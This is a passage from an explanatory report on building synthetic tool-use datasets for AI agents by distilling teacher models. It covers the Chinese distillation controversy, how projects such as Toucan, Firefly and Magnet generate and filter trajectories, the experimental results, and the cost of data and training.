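In a later post, Lambert argued more from how companies train models. A teacher's text is most useful at the SFT stage, when a developer moves into a new field and the student needs examples to start from. A long process of filtering and RL follows, in which the student has to learn from its own attempts. As companies spend more of their effort on RL, he expects distillation to matter less. He also thought Claude Fable 5 had probably appeared too late to influence Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.

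Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, makes much the same argument. He points out that DeepSeek trained one version of its R1 model by RL alone, with no example reasoning to start from. The process was less efficient and the result a little odd, but it worked. He argues that if Chinese companies lost access to American models, they could pay human experts to write examples, as American companies already do. The Chinese companies use models because models are cheaper. Millidge and Lambert have first-hand experience of this kind of training, but both have also worked on models trained on other models' outputs, so they are not neutral about the practice.

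Their argument is weaker for the other jobs a closed model can do. Millidge says the hard parts of RL are building varied environments and reliable verifiers. Anthropic claims that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its RL environments, and that Zhipu had Claude write tasks and tests and score training data. None of this work requires the student model to copy Claude's text. If Anthropic is right, closed models helped with the work that Millidge expects Chinese companies to do for themselves. Lambert doubts that they helped much, because model graders are unreliable in RL and the strongest models cost too much to use at the scale of RL.

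Anthropic also says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. That makes a real effect plausible, but it doesn't show how much any particular Chinese model gained. The best test would be to train the same model with and without Claude's outputs, but only the accused companies could do that with their own training recipes. Even Just Security's article, which argues for sanctions, acknowledges that the gain is difficult to measure from outside.

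Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 training examples for Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In early 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating programming agents, then used the plans to train a smaller model. According to AsiaOne's text of the investigation, government documents encourage distillation in general but don't tell companies to distil American models.

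These examples show that the practice is common in China, but they provide little evidence of how much it contributes to the leading models. Most are similar in size and method to the open datasets in the earlier sections, and a project with 10,750 examples is far smaller than a campaign with 151 million exchanges.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the closest thing to a natural experiment on how much distillation matters. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*). Anthropic has not accused ByteDance of distillation, and several smaller Chinese companies that it did accuse have since overtaken ByteDance's models. This is consistent with distillation giving a real advantage, but ByteDance is a single company that differs from its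 rivals in many other ways, and outsiders can't tell how strictly its researchers followed the ban.

The most recent evidence is a delay at Z.ai, which had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that one person familiar with the matter told Reuters the delay was partly due to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released that November, so its size could also have contributed to the delay.

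American chip policy makes the delays harder to interpret. Since 19 November, a US rule has restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the rule applies above the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule came too late to explain much of GLM-5.5's first delay, but it could push the release from the end of the year into 2027. Moonshot reportedly relied on Nvidia chips abroad to develop Kimi K3. If it loses that access completely, it expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more. A late Kimi K4 would therefore be weak evidence of how much distillation matters.

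The barriers have not cut Chinese companies off from American teacher models either. Moonshot reportedly began distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). If GLM-5.5 does appear by the end of the year, the safeguards will have delayed Z.ai by a month or two at most. Such a short delay would suggest that distillation speeds up Z.ai's work but is not the core of its strategy.

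## Generating and filtering the data

Besides a teacher model and permission to use it, building a dataset requires tools for the teacher to call, tasks for it to attempt and a way to reject its mistakes. This section uses Toucan as its main example because Xu and colleagues described every stage of its production in October 2025 and reported losses as well as gains. Other projects made different choices at almost every stage, and a few experiments show which choices affect the student model.

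### Finding tools that work

Toucan's tools come from Model Context Protocol servers, which publish a machine-readable list of their tools so that any compatible harness can call them. Xu and colleagues collected descriptions of about 2,800 servers from GitHub and from Smithery, an online registry. They kept the 871 they could reach over the internet without credentials such as an API key. Then they ran test questions through the tools and dropped the servers that returned errors, which left 495.

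The rule about credentials also limits what the tools can do. Services that hold a user's own data, such as GitHub and Notion, need a login, so Toucan leaves them out. *Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also required that no call affect a later one, and kept 240 of about 3,000 servers, with 993 tools. Tools like these can look up a forecast or a web domain, but they can't cancel an order, so an assistant that has to change records needs practice on a system that the builder controls.

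Prabhakar and colleagues used a simulated shop and airline of this kind, with 15 tools that read the database and 13 that change it. The tools are ordinary Python functions, so their outputs are repeatable, and software can compare the database before and after a conversation. The drawback is the narrow range of 28 tools, compared with more than 2,000 in Toucan.

A model can also imitate the tools, as Qwen3-32B did for the new part of UniToolCall. *ASTRA* (2026) describes a mixture of real and imitated tools, drawn from 19,036 tool descriptions. If a server isn't running, a model makes up the replies, using a history of earlier calls to keep later replies consistent. The software makes 20% of the imitated calls fail, as real services sometimes do. Toucan's filters, by contrast, remove trajectories with failed tool replies, so the dataset has few examples of an agent coping with an outage.

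As a compromise between real and imitated tools, Lu and colleagues recorded real replies once and used a simulator to replay them during training, because replies such as weather reports and share prices change from day to day. Across 124,765 calls in their tests, the simulator returned a recorded reply 51.5% of the time. For another 13.8% of calls, a model wrote a reply based on similar recordings. The remaining 34.7% returned an error because no recording matched closely enough.

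Those errors could cause an agent to be penalized for finding a valid route that nobody had recorded. The researchers think this is rare, because 66.8% of the calls in failed attempts differed substantially from the recordings, compared with 13.8% in successful ones. But the comparison is partly circular, since some attempts may have failed because the simulator rejected a reasonable but unrecorded call.

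### Writing the task before or after the calls

Toucan started by generating tasks. Five open-weight models each received lists of tools and wrote requests that would need up to three of them, without naming the tools. Some prompts listed tools from one server and others from several. This method is simple and produces varied requests, but at that stage nobody knows whether the tools can fulfil them, and there is no correct answer to compare a teacher's attempt with.

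The alternative is to choose the calls first and then write a task that fits them. Prabhakar and colleagues had a model write a customer's instruction together with the calls that would fulfil it and the expected answer. Software ran the calls in the simulated shop and checked them against the shop's rules, which the researchers had written as Python tests. A panel of models then voted on whether the calls did what the customer wanted. If a task failed, the model received a summary of the problems and tried again, up to three times for the shop and five for the airline. With this feedback, 70% of the tasks passed, compared with 28% without it.

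They made harder tasks by joining two or more that had already passed. The joined tasks needed another check against the rules, because tasks that pass separately can conflict when combined. For example, a customer can't both return and cancel the same order. Models acted out the conversation only after these steps.

*Magnet* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) planned the calls with a graph of 5,011 functions. An arrow from one function to another means the second can use the first one's output, and a random walk along the arrows gives a plausible sequence of calls. For each step, a model wrote a user request and turned it into a real call, and the result was available for the next step.

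The researchers also edited the sequences to create situations that agents often handle badly:

- Inserting a function adds a step that the user never mentions. If a user asks for a distance in kilometres and the tool replies in miles, the agent has to convert it.
- Merging two turns produces one request that needs several calls.
- Splitting a turn leaves out a detail or a tool, so the agent has to ask a question.

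The teacher, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the correct calls as hints while generating the trajectories. The hints let it produce better examples than it could have alone, which may explain how a student with 14 billion parameters outperformed it, scoring 68.01 on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL V3).

In Firefly, the closed model Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored real tools before it had a task, then picked some of its calls and wrote a question that their results would answer. For example, after looking up the registration records of amazon.com and netflix.com, it asked which domain was older and by how many years. The answer (amazon.com, by three years) came from the recorded replies. In an early trial, the model chose tools at random and nearly all its questions needed only one lookup, so Lu and colleagues added a graph similar to Magnet's.

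Starting from the calls also makes it easier to target a student model's weaknesses. In SENTINEL, Wang and colleagues ran a valid sequence of calls and then wrote a request around the student's earlier mistakes. If the student had picked the wrong product, the new request might involve several products with similar names. This approach loses some variety, because the tasks can only cover what the first model tried. ASTRA therefore uses both orders, writing some tasks from tested sequences and others from the server descriptions alone.

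### Checking tasks and trajectories

Before any teacher attempted Toucan's tasks, Kimi-K2 scored them from 1 to 5 on six criteria:

- how difficult it is to choose the right tools
- whether other tools could do the job equally well
- the quality of the question
- how realistic the situation is
- how easily someone could verify the answer
- whether the tools' replies would stay the same over time

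GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-32B then attempted the remaining tasks in two different harnesses. Rule-based filters removed trajectories in which the model couldn't connect to a server or made no tool call, as well as those containing file paths from the researchers' machines. Software also recorded whether the model had used the expected tools in the expected order. Finally, GPT-OSS-120B scored each trajectory for completeness and conciseness.

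The published dataset includes these scores, some of which are low. In one sample record, a user wants an outline of a company policy document, a date changed throughout it and some footnotes added. The teacher used one of the three expected tools, and the judge gave it 2 out of 5 for completeness. For their own training, Xu and colleagues selected 119,300 trajectories, about 8% of the total, that had top marks for question quality and realism, scored at least 4 for completeness and conciseness, and used every expected tool. Training on the whole dataset may therefore not reproduce their results.

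Each type of check finds different mistakes. In the table, a customer has asked the shop's assistant to cancel order 4417.

| Check | A mistake it finds | A mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The call has no order number | The call uses the wrong tool |
| Execution | The order number doesn't exist | The agent cancels order 4471, which is someone else's |
| Shop rules | The order has already shipped | The agent cancels an order that the customer wanted to keep |
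| Final state | The database shows the wrong order as cancelled | The agent tells the customer the wrong refund date |
| Model judge | The reply is confusing or incomplete | The reply is fluent but contains a wrong number |

Comparing the final state with a reference is the strongest of these checks for tasks that change the database. It is useless on its own for the earlier question about when order 4417 would arrive, because answering that question should leave the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would pass. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore also checked that the agent's replies contained the expected information. About 67% of their simulated conversations passed both checks.

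The simulated customer caused some of the failures, because the model playing the customer can drift away from its instructions over a long conversation. The researchers had that model write four versions of each message and choose the best. On the retail test tasks, this raised the average success rate of GPT-4o, which played the assistant, from 62.8% to 67.0% and made the results more consistent.

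Each message in a conversation can also sound natural but have nothing to do with the one before, a flaw that a judge of fluency would overlook. For UniToolCall, Liang and colleagues required every later user message to contain a concrete value from the previous turn, such as a transaction number. If several attempts failed, the software put the value at the front of the message. This satisfied the rule without making the value relevant, so a model also scored whether the value mattered to the request.

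Model judges are convenient but make many mistakes. Lu and colleagues gave human annotators 50 Firefly tasks that a model judge had accepted and 50 that it had rejected, without saying which were which. The annotators found 78% of the accepted tasks and 38% of the rejected ones sound. In total, the judge had accepted 5,144 of 9,275 tasks. If the samples are typical, it kept about 1,100 flawed tasks and discarded about 1,600 sound ones. The filtering would have raised the share of sound tasks from roughly 60% to 78%.

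The audit also gives reason to doubt that writing the task last guarantees a correct answer. The tools' replies supported every part of the recorded answer in only 80% of the accepted tasks. With a real reply, the model doesn't have to invent the facts, but it can still misread the reply or add something the tool never returned.

Averaging several scores can also hide a failure on one of them. *ASTRA* rates each trajectory on seven measures, including how well the agent understood the request, whether its calls succeeded and how good the final answer was, and takes the plain average. A trajectory with full marks on six measures and zero for its final answer would still score 0.86. A separate minimum for the final answer, like Toucan's minimum for completeness, would reject it.

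### What Toucan's students gained and lost

Toucan's basic pipeline produces one request at a time, always with suitable tools available. Xu and colleagues extended it in three ways. They swapped tool lists between tasks to create requests that the agent can't fulfil, and kept only trajectories in which the teacher made no tool call. They also had models rewrite tasks for different kinds of user or with extra conditions. For longer conversations, they had models split a complex task into several questions or add follow-ups.

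They then trained Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on progressively larger mixtures. The table shows its percentage scores on BFCL V3 overall, on the BFCL questions for which no tool is suitable, and on τ-bench's simulated retail help desk.

| Training data | BFCL V3 overall | No suitable tool | Retail help desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.69 | 68.46 | 44.46 |
| Single requests | 60.16 | 46.88 | 36.95 |
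| Plus requests with no suitable tool | 64.74 | 77.85 | 41.63 |
| Plus rewritten tasks | 64.56 | 75.45 | 43.70 |
| Plus longer conversations | 65.09 | 75.96 | 48.48 |

Training only on examples of successful tool use taught the model to call tools when it shouldn't. It also lowered the model's help-desk score, and only adding the longer conversations raised that score above its starting point. The overall BFCL score rose in the meantime, so a builder who checked only that score would have missed both problems. Each training mixture was larger than the one before, so the later gains may partly come from more data.

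With the full mixture, all three sizes of student improved overall, and the larger ones gained more.

| Student | BFCL V3 overall | Simple single-turn calls | Multi-turn conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.10 → 58.26 | 84.19 → 78.52 | 12.88 → 22.62 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.69 → 65.09 | 83.38 → 85.42 | 19.75 → 35.25 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.73 → 70.45 | 85.58 → 87.12 | 26.38 → 46.50 |

The 32B student scored just above the 70.32 of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.5 Preview. Most of the improvement came from longer conversations. The 7B student lost almost six points on the simple calls it had already handled well, and its score on a simulated telecoms help desk fell from 16.70 to 10.50. This may be because a small model has less capacity to learn long conversations without losing skills it already had, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

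The 14B student also appears to have lost 11 points on a BFCL test of whether a model calls a tool when one is suitable. Scores on that test move in steps of about 5.6 points, which fits a test of only 18 questions, so the loss amounts to two questions.

Lu and colleagues compared Firefly with Toucan on Tau2-Bench, a newer set of help-desk tests. Firefly's 4-billion-parameter student averaged 45.2, and Toucan's 32-billion-parameter student averaged 31.6. The gap is weak evidence that Firefly's data is better, because its student started from a newer model that scored about 35 before training, and it learned by reinforcement learning instead of copying trajectories.

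### Which choices made the most difference

Raoof and colleagues tested the stages of their pipeline separately, in more than 100 experiments. Most of these experiments used the same 8B student, benchmarks and number of trajectories (10,000) as their comparison of teachers.

The source of the tasks mattered most. Across 95 sources, the score on the SWE-bench Verified sample ranged from 0% to over 30%. With so many sources, chance alone would produce some spread, but the standard errors were below two points. No source was best on every benchmark. Synthetic bugs from SWE-smith gave 32.3% on SWE-bench but only 6.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while questions from Super User, a forum for computer problems, gave 13.3% on SWE-bench and 10.9% on Terminal-Bench. Mixing the top four sources produced a more balanced student than using the top one alone and raised the average over the three benchmarks from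 16.7% to 18.2%.

The researchers tried six methods of rewriting the tasks, and at this scale none beat the original tasks when the three benchmarks were weighted equally. Making tasks harder lowered the SWE-bench score from 20.7% to 10.7%. Adding constraints raised it to 24.3% but lowered the Terminal-Bench score from 9.0% to 5.6%.

Selecting tasks helped more. Students did best when trained on the tasks that drew the longest responses from GPT-5, which the project treated as a sign of difficulty. They averaged 17.4%, against 14.1% for a random selection of tasks. But the tasks with the shortest responses also beat the random selection, at 16.0%, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The random selection may also have scored low by chance.

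Among the filters for finished trajectories, the five-turn minimum described earlier did best, averaging 19.9%. Removing trajectories that ran out of time averaged 18.4%, and removing those in which the agent delegated work to another agent averaged 17.1%.

The finding on rewriting changed when the dataset grew. Collecting more attempts at the same tasks stopped helping after about 31,600 trajectories. One of the four sources, a forum about the cryptocurrency Tezos, had only 997 different tasks, so models rewrote them into more than 21,000 versions. A 32B student trained on 100,000 trajectories from the resulting mixture scored 55.7% on the SWE-bench sample and 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Without rewriting, it scored 45.3% and 21.7% on the same number of trajectories from the same four sources.

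The two results are compatible because a rewritten task replaces an original one in a small dataset, but in a large dataset it replaces another attempt at a task the student has already seen many times. Tasks with long model responses also had more attempts in the larger mixture, so rewriting may not explain all of the improvement.

The best source of tasks for imitating a teacher may not be the best for RL. When Raoof and colleagues compared eight task sources for RL, short Python exercises ranked first and SWE-smith ranked sixth. However, the student had already trained on SWE-smith trajectories before RL, so it probably had less to gain from more SWE-smith tasks.

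### How much of a long trajectory to train on

Even a good trajectory may be too long to use in full. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained Qwen3-8B on about 59,400 command-line trajectories generated by DeepSeek-V3.2. They cut the trajectories off after roughly 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens and kept everything else the same. Each resulting model attempted every task in the first version of Terminal-Bench eight times.

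| Cut-off in tokens | Training time in hours | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved at least six times | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10.2 | 24 | 4 | 78 |
| 8,000 | 21.7 | 25 | 8 | 97 |
| 12,000 | 35.4 | 29 | 9 | 111 |
| 16,000 | 50.8 | 26 | 9 | 110 |

Going from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens mainly made the student more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. Going from 12,000 to 16,000 added 15 hours of training without increasing the number of successful attempts. The 12,000-token student also solved three more tasks than the 16,000-token one, but the researchers measured variation by repeating only the tests, so we don't know how much a second training run would change the results.

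The cut-off also affected when the students stopped working. With 4,000 tokens they tended to stop too early, possibly because only the short trajectories in their training data included an ending. With 16,000 tokens they continued longer than necessary, and successful attempts averaged 12.7 rounds, up from 10.8 with 12,000.

Dang and colleagues suggest that the late parts of trajectories are harder to learn because they vary so much. By that stage, each agent has its own history of edits, errors and repairs, and the dataset contains few similar cases. Their remedy is to train in two stages. The student first learns from all trajectories up to 8,000 tokens. It then continues with a selection of the longer ones, ranked by how predictable it finds the next stretch:

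$$s = \frac{\log p_1(x_{a+1} \mid x_{\le a}) + \dots + \log p_1(x_b \mid x_{<b})}{b - a}.$$

Here $a$ is the first cut-off, $b$ is the second, and $p_1$ is the probability the student assigns to each token after the first stage. A score near zero means the student would have written almost the same text.

With a second cut-off of 16,000 tokens, training on the most predictable three quarters of the data raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126 and the number of tasks solved at least six times from 9 to 14. Training on the most predictable half gave 122 successes and cut total training time by 23%.

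The order of training may matter as much as the selection. At 16,000 tokens, the least predictable half gave 120 successes, almost as many as the most predictable half. Selection made a clearer difference at 12,000 tokens, where the most predictable quarter gave 125 successes, compared with 108 for the least predictable quarter.

The best cut-off probably depends on the student, the teacher and the tasks, and this study used only one student and one teacher. A builder can start with a run at 8,000 tokens, which took less than half as long as one at 16,000, and use the resulting model to test whether longer trajectories help.

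## What a dataset costs

Generating 100,000 tool-use trajectories can cost from about $15,000 to more than $500,000. Most of the difference comes from the teacher model's price, the length of the trajectories and the share kept after filtering. Finding a good recipe can cost more than generating the final dataset, because testing each idea requires its own trajectories and training run.

### A formula for one kept trajectory

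A builder pays for every attempt, including those that the filters later reject. The cost of one trajectory that reaches the dataset is therefore

$$C = \frac{w + n\,(p_u U + p_c K + p_o O + p_e H + j)}{n\,s}.$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $w$ | Cost of writing one task, including any environment built for it |
| $n$ | Number of attempts at each task |
| $U$, $K$, $O$ | New input, cached input and output tokens in one attempt |
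| $p_u$, $p_c$, $p_o$ | Prices of those three kinds of token |
| $H$, $p_e$ | Hours the environment runs in one attempt, and its price per hour |
| $j$ | Cost of judging one attempt |
| $s$ | Share of attempts that survive filtering |

Suppose a task costs $0.05 to write and the teacher tries it twice, at $0.20 per attempt including judging. Each kept trajectory then costs $0.45 if half of all attempts are kept and $0.90 if a quarter are. More attempts per task spread the cost of writing the task over more trajectories, but in OpenThoughts-Agent extra attempts at the same tasks eventually stopped helping the student.

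### Why long trajectories are expensive

A language model keeps no state between calls, so the harness resends the whole conversation at every turn. If the first call contains 1,000 tokens and each turn adds another 1,000, ten calls contain 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 input tokens. For $T$ turns of $m$ tokens the total is $mT(T+1)/2$, so doubling the number of turns almost quadruples the input.

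Providers reduce this cost with caching. They store the model's work on the earlier text and charge less when the next call starts with that text. According to *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a study of how to spend a budget for teacher output, cached input typically costs about a tenth as much as new input, and output costs four to five times as much as new input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a steeper discount, with prices per million tokens of $8 for input, $0.20 for cached input and $40 for output. The table applies these prices to the input alone.

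| | Input tokens without caching | Cost | Input tokens with caching | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 55,000 new | $0.44 | 10,000 new, 45,000 cached | $0.09 |
| 20 turns | 210,000 new | $1.68 | 20,000 new, 190,000 cached | $0.20 |

The cached tokens still grow with the square of the number of turns, so they become a large expense in long tasks. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen et al., 2026) analysed 100 programming trajectories from SWE-smith, scaled to 32,000 tokens. On average, each used 35 calls, about 749,000 cached tokens, 24,000 new input tokens and 7,700 output tokens. With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the teacher, cached input made up 54% of the cost of a trajectory.

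Caching works only while the beginning of the conversation stays the same. A harness that deletes old tool replies to save space changes the beginning, so the provider charges full price for everything after the change.

### Budgets for 100,000 trajectories

One attempt by Claude Fable 5.2 costs $0.65 at the token counts from SERA. Shen and colleagues instead used the open-weight GLM-4.5-Air as their teacher, and paid its developer, Z.ai, $0.036 per attempt in January 2026. When they ran the model themselves, each attempt took 0.065 hours on an Nvidia H100, or $0.13 at a rental price of $2 an hour.

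The budgets below allow one attempt per task and add $0.11 to each attempt. Writing the task accounts for $0.05, close to the $0.054 that Shen and colleagues report for a SWE-smith task. Another $0.05 covers half an hour on a small cloud machine, at an assumed $0.10 an hour. The remaining $0.01 is for judging and is probably more than needed. In *AgentHER* (2026), which presents a method for reusing failed trajectories, judging and relabelling 3,000 of them cost at most $2.98.

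| Teacher | All attempts survive | 80% survive | 50% survive | 15% survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $76,000 | $95,000 | $152,000 | $508,000 |
| GLM-4.5-Air as a service | $15,000 | $18,000 | $29,000 | $97,000 |
| GLM-4.5-Air on rented processors | $24,000 | $30,000 | $48,000 | $160,000 |

Real projects cover this whole range. *Fisher-R1* (2026), which trained a model for statistical analysis, kept 3,851 of 4,611 trajectories by Claude Sonnet 4.6, or 83.5%. AgentInstruct kept about 15 trajectories for every 100 instructions. A stronger teacher should lose fewer attempts, but this rarely makes up for such a large difference in price. If 80% of Fable's attempts survived, GLM-4.5-Air as a service would still be cheaper per surviving trajectory as long as more than about 15% of its attempts survived.

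The cheapest teacher accounts for only a quarter of the cost of an attempt. Tasks, environments and judging make up the rest, so an even cheaper teacher would save little.

Renting processors costs more than using the service here, probably because a provider can keep its processors busy with many customers' requests. The rental price would have to fall to about $0.55 an hour to match the service's cost. A builder may still prefer to rent, since a service can change its prices or its model halfway through a project.

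The Fable estimate could be too low. Providers bill hidden reasoning as output, so every 10,000 reasoning tokens would add $0.40 to the cost of an attempt. Anthropic's rate card for its 5.1 models also lists cache storage at 1.25 times the input price. If the same terms apply to Fable 5.2, they would add another $0.05 per attempt.

A model's input and output prices are a poor guide to the cost of a trajectory, because the price of cached input also matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10 for input and $50 for output, both a quarter more than Fable 5.2, but $1 for cached input, five times Fable's price. The same attempt would cost about $1.38 with Astra, more than twice as much as with Fable. It would cost $0.28 with the smaller GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI lists at $2 for input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 versions of both models.

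Discounts for slow processing suit writing and judging tasks, which usually take one call each, much better than long trajectories. OpenAI's *Flagship models* page lists 30% off standard rates for certain requests if the customer will wait up to two hours for the answer, and 40% off for up to eight hours. A trajectory of 35 calls, each depending on the one before, could then take almost three days at the smaller discount or almost twelve at the larger. Anthropic charges half price for batch processing, but the rate card lists cache storage for only five minutes or an hour. If every call came too late to use the cache, the input for one Fable attempt would cost about $3.10 even at half price.

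### What builders report

Alpaca's demonstrations cost about a cent each in 2023, but they were single answers without tool calls. Published costs for agent data vary widely.

| Dataset or method | Cost per trajectory | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| SERA, GLM-4.5-Air | $0.04 to $0.13 | Trajectories, as a service or on rented processors |
| SWE-smith, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $0.47 | Tasks and trajectories |
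| AgentSynth | $0.60 | Computer-use tasks with five follow-up steps |
| OpenSWE | About $113 | Environments, trajectories and selection |

*AgentSynth* (2025) generates practice tasks in using ordinary computer programs. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenSWE, a collection of 45,320 software environments with tests. OpenSWE cost about $1.47 million and produced about 13,000 training trajectories.

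The environments cost $891,000, or almost $20 each. For each one, agents studied a code repository, installed the right software and wrote a test that failed before the correct fix and passed after it. GLM-4.7 then attempted every task four times, and the researchers kept only correct trajectories from tasks it had solved once or twice. This excluded tasks that were too easy and tasks it couldn't solve. They kept 13,000 trajectories from at least 181,000 attempts, or about 7% at most. Sampling and selection cost another $576,000, or $44 per kept trajectory.

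The $113 figure makes the project look like somewhat worse value than it is, because Fu and colleagues published all the environments. Another group can run a new teacher in them, or use them for RL, without paying the $891,000 again.

SERA, by contrast, ran no tests. A teacher changes a code repository, describes the change, then tries to reproduce it from the description alone. Software checks how many lines of the first version reappear in the second. SERA compared thresholds for this check on sets of up to 7,400 trajectories, and students trained on completely unchecked attempts did about as well as the others. Skipping the check raises the survival rate to nearly 100% and removes the cost of building tests. The finding may not apply to other kinds of task, since in *CLI-Universe* the student got worse when its training data included failed attempts.

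Shen and colleagues' claim that SERA is 57 times cheaper than SWE-smith for the same performance overstates the benefit of the method. The SWE-smith result in their comparison came from an older student model and a different teacher. Their $60 cost for SERA is also an estimate from a fitted curve, below the smallest budget they tested. With the same teacher, student and number of examples, SERA's student solved 30.0% of SWE-bench Verified problems and SWE-smith's solved 25.3%.

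Rented or owned processors can be expensive if they aren't fully used. *Creating highly efficient agents*, from the cloud company Lambda, produced about 450 million tokens of tool-use data with three open-weight teachers on 184 H100s over "a few days". At $2 per GPU-hour, three full days would cost about $26,000, or $59 per million tokens. This is more than Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2's output, although a fair comparison would also count the input the teachers read.

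### Paying for less teaching

Letting the student start the task makes an expensive teacher cheaper to use. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* first trained a student on 1,520 full command-line demonstrations. The student then attempted some of the same tasks, and the teacher took over at a random point for three turns. A student trained on a mixture of 760 demonstrations and 760 of these short continuations scored 5.4 points higher than the best student trained on demonstrations alone, and the teacher's work cost 83% less. The saving is much more certain than the improvement, because with only 70 test tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 10.4 points.

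The timing of a filter also affects the cost. In the same study, calling the teacher only when the student had failed cut the teacher's cost by 30% on a search task and 42% on a simulated household task. Accuracy was 0.5 points lower on the search task and 1.4 points lower on the household task, but only the search-task difference was statistically clear. Discarding the teacher's failed attempts afterwards did not reduce the teacher's cost, because the researchers had already paid for them.

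Builders can also use the expensive model only for the trajectories. *WorkFactory* (2026), which builds office tasks for agents, uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write and repair the tasks and GLM-5.3 to solve them. It reports the number of tokens used in construction, so readers can calculate the cost at current prices.

### Experiments can cost more than the data

Each of Raoof and colleagues' training runs on 10,000 trajectories took 160 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GH200 processors. At $2 an hour, the rate Shen and colleagues assume for the similar H100, each run would cost $320. More than 100 such runs would cost over $32,000, excluding the cost of the data.

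The data probably cost more. The researchers generated 10,000 trajectories for each strategy they tested, or up to a million in total, ten times the size of the finished dataset. Shen and colleagues paid $0.114 per attempt for GLM-4.6, a close relative of the GLM-4.7 teacher that Raoof and colleagues used. At that price, a million attempts would cost $114,000 and the final 100,000 would cost $11,400. Some experiments may have reused trajectories, but even a third of a million attempts would cost more than three times as much as the final set.

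Testing the student models adds to the cost. Raoof and colleagues ran each one three times on 289 tasks, so testing 100 models would take 86,700 attempts. A small model is cheap to run, but every attempt still needs a working environment.

RL experiments cost even more. Raoof and colleagues' main RL run used 24 A100 GPUs for about 46 hours, or roughly 1,100 GPU-hours, to train an 8-billion-parameter model. Shen and colleagues estimate that DeepSWE, a 32-billion-parameter programming agent trained by RL, cost $18,360 in compute. They estimate the full cost of data and training for a SERA model that matches it to be $1,920.

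Cutting back on experiments makes their results less reliable. Shen and colleagues repeated their evaluations with three random seeds and still warn against trusting differences under three points. They add that such repetition becomes very expensive for projects that rely on a closed teacher model. A builder who spends the whole budget on one large dataset may never learn which of its features helped.

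### The price of human work

Few dataset builders publish what they paid people to write trajectories. *AgentSynth* estimates the cost of human-made datasets by assuming wages of $2 to $25 an hour. The $0.60 it spends on a synthetic trajectory would pay for 18 minutes of a person's time at the lowest wage and less than a minute and a half at the highest.

If a person took half an hour to write each trajectory, 100,000 of them would take 50,000 hours and cost between $100,000 and $1.25 million, at $2 to $25 an hour. The lower figure is close to the Fable budget with an 80% survival rate. But few programmers would work for $2 an hour, and a difficult software repair can take far longer than half an hour. Human work also needs checking, so the survival rate applies to it too.

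Synthetic datasets also need some human work. According to *SWE-smith* (2025), setting up each repository took about eight minutes of labour, or 17 hours for all 128. Published costs generally leave out the researchers' time. SERA's $2,000 covers computing for one model but not the salaries of the small team that developed the method, and the OpenThoughts-Agent paper has 50 authors.

### Who pays

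A single person can afford a small dataset. In SERA's experiments, 400 trajectories raised the student's score on SWE-bench Verified from 24.4% to 33.5%, at an estimated cost of $37 for data and training. Going from 7,400 to 16,000 trajectories roughly doubled the cost, from $679 to $1,469, but raised the score only from 44.0% to 46.6%. A volunteer with a narrow task may therefore be better off stopping early.

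University groups can often use processors they already have. The roughly 8,700 training examples for *MapCoder-Lite* (2025), a small model that plays several roles in a programming team, took about a week to produce on two A100s, plus $20 to $30 for a commercial service. At the $1.05 an hour that *AgentHER* assumes for an A100, each example would cost around five cents.

Larger academic projects depend on donations. Raoof and colleagues thank public supercomputing centres in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, along with several companies and foundations. Shen and colleagues used 32 GPUs and had support from Schmidt Sciences and the Laude Institute, which also supported OpenThoughts-Agent. Universities can use supercomputer time to run an open-weight teacher but not to pay for a closed one, which gives them another reason to choose open weights.

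Companies can afford more, and some benefit from the publicity. Lambda rents out processors, and its dataset gives developers a reason to train models on them. Even for a company, though, a large cluster is a risky commitment. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects that buying a model's outputs is a way of renting computing power, because customers pay only for what they use and don't need their own cluster. He adds that it is one of the few ways for organisations with more money than processors, such as Chinese laboratories under export controls, to get more computing power. His own team used supercomputer time and research credits to make synthetic data for Olmo 3, because it had neither the processors nor the cash.

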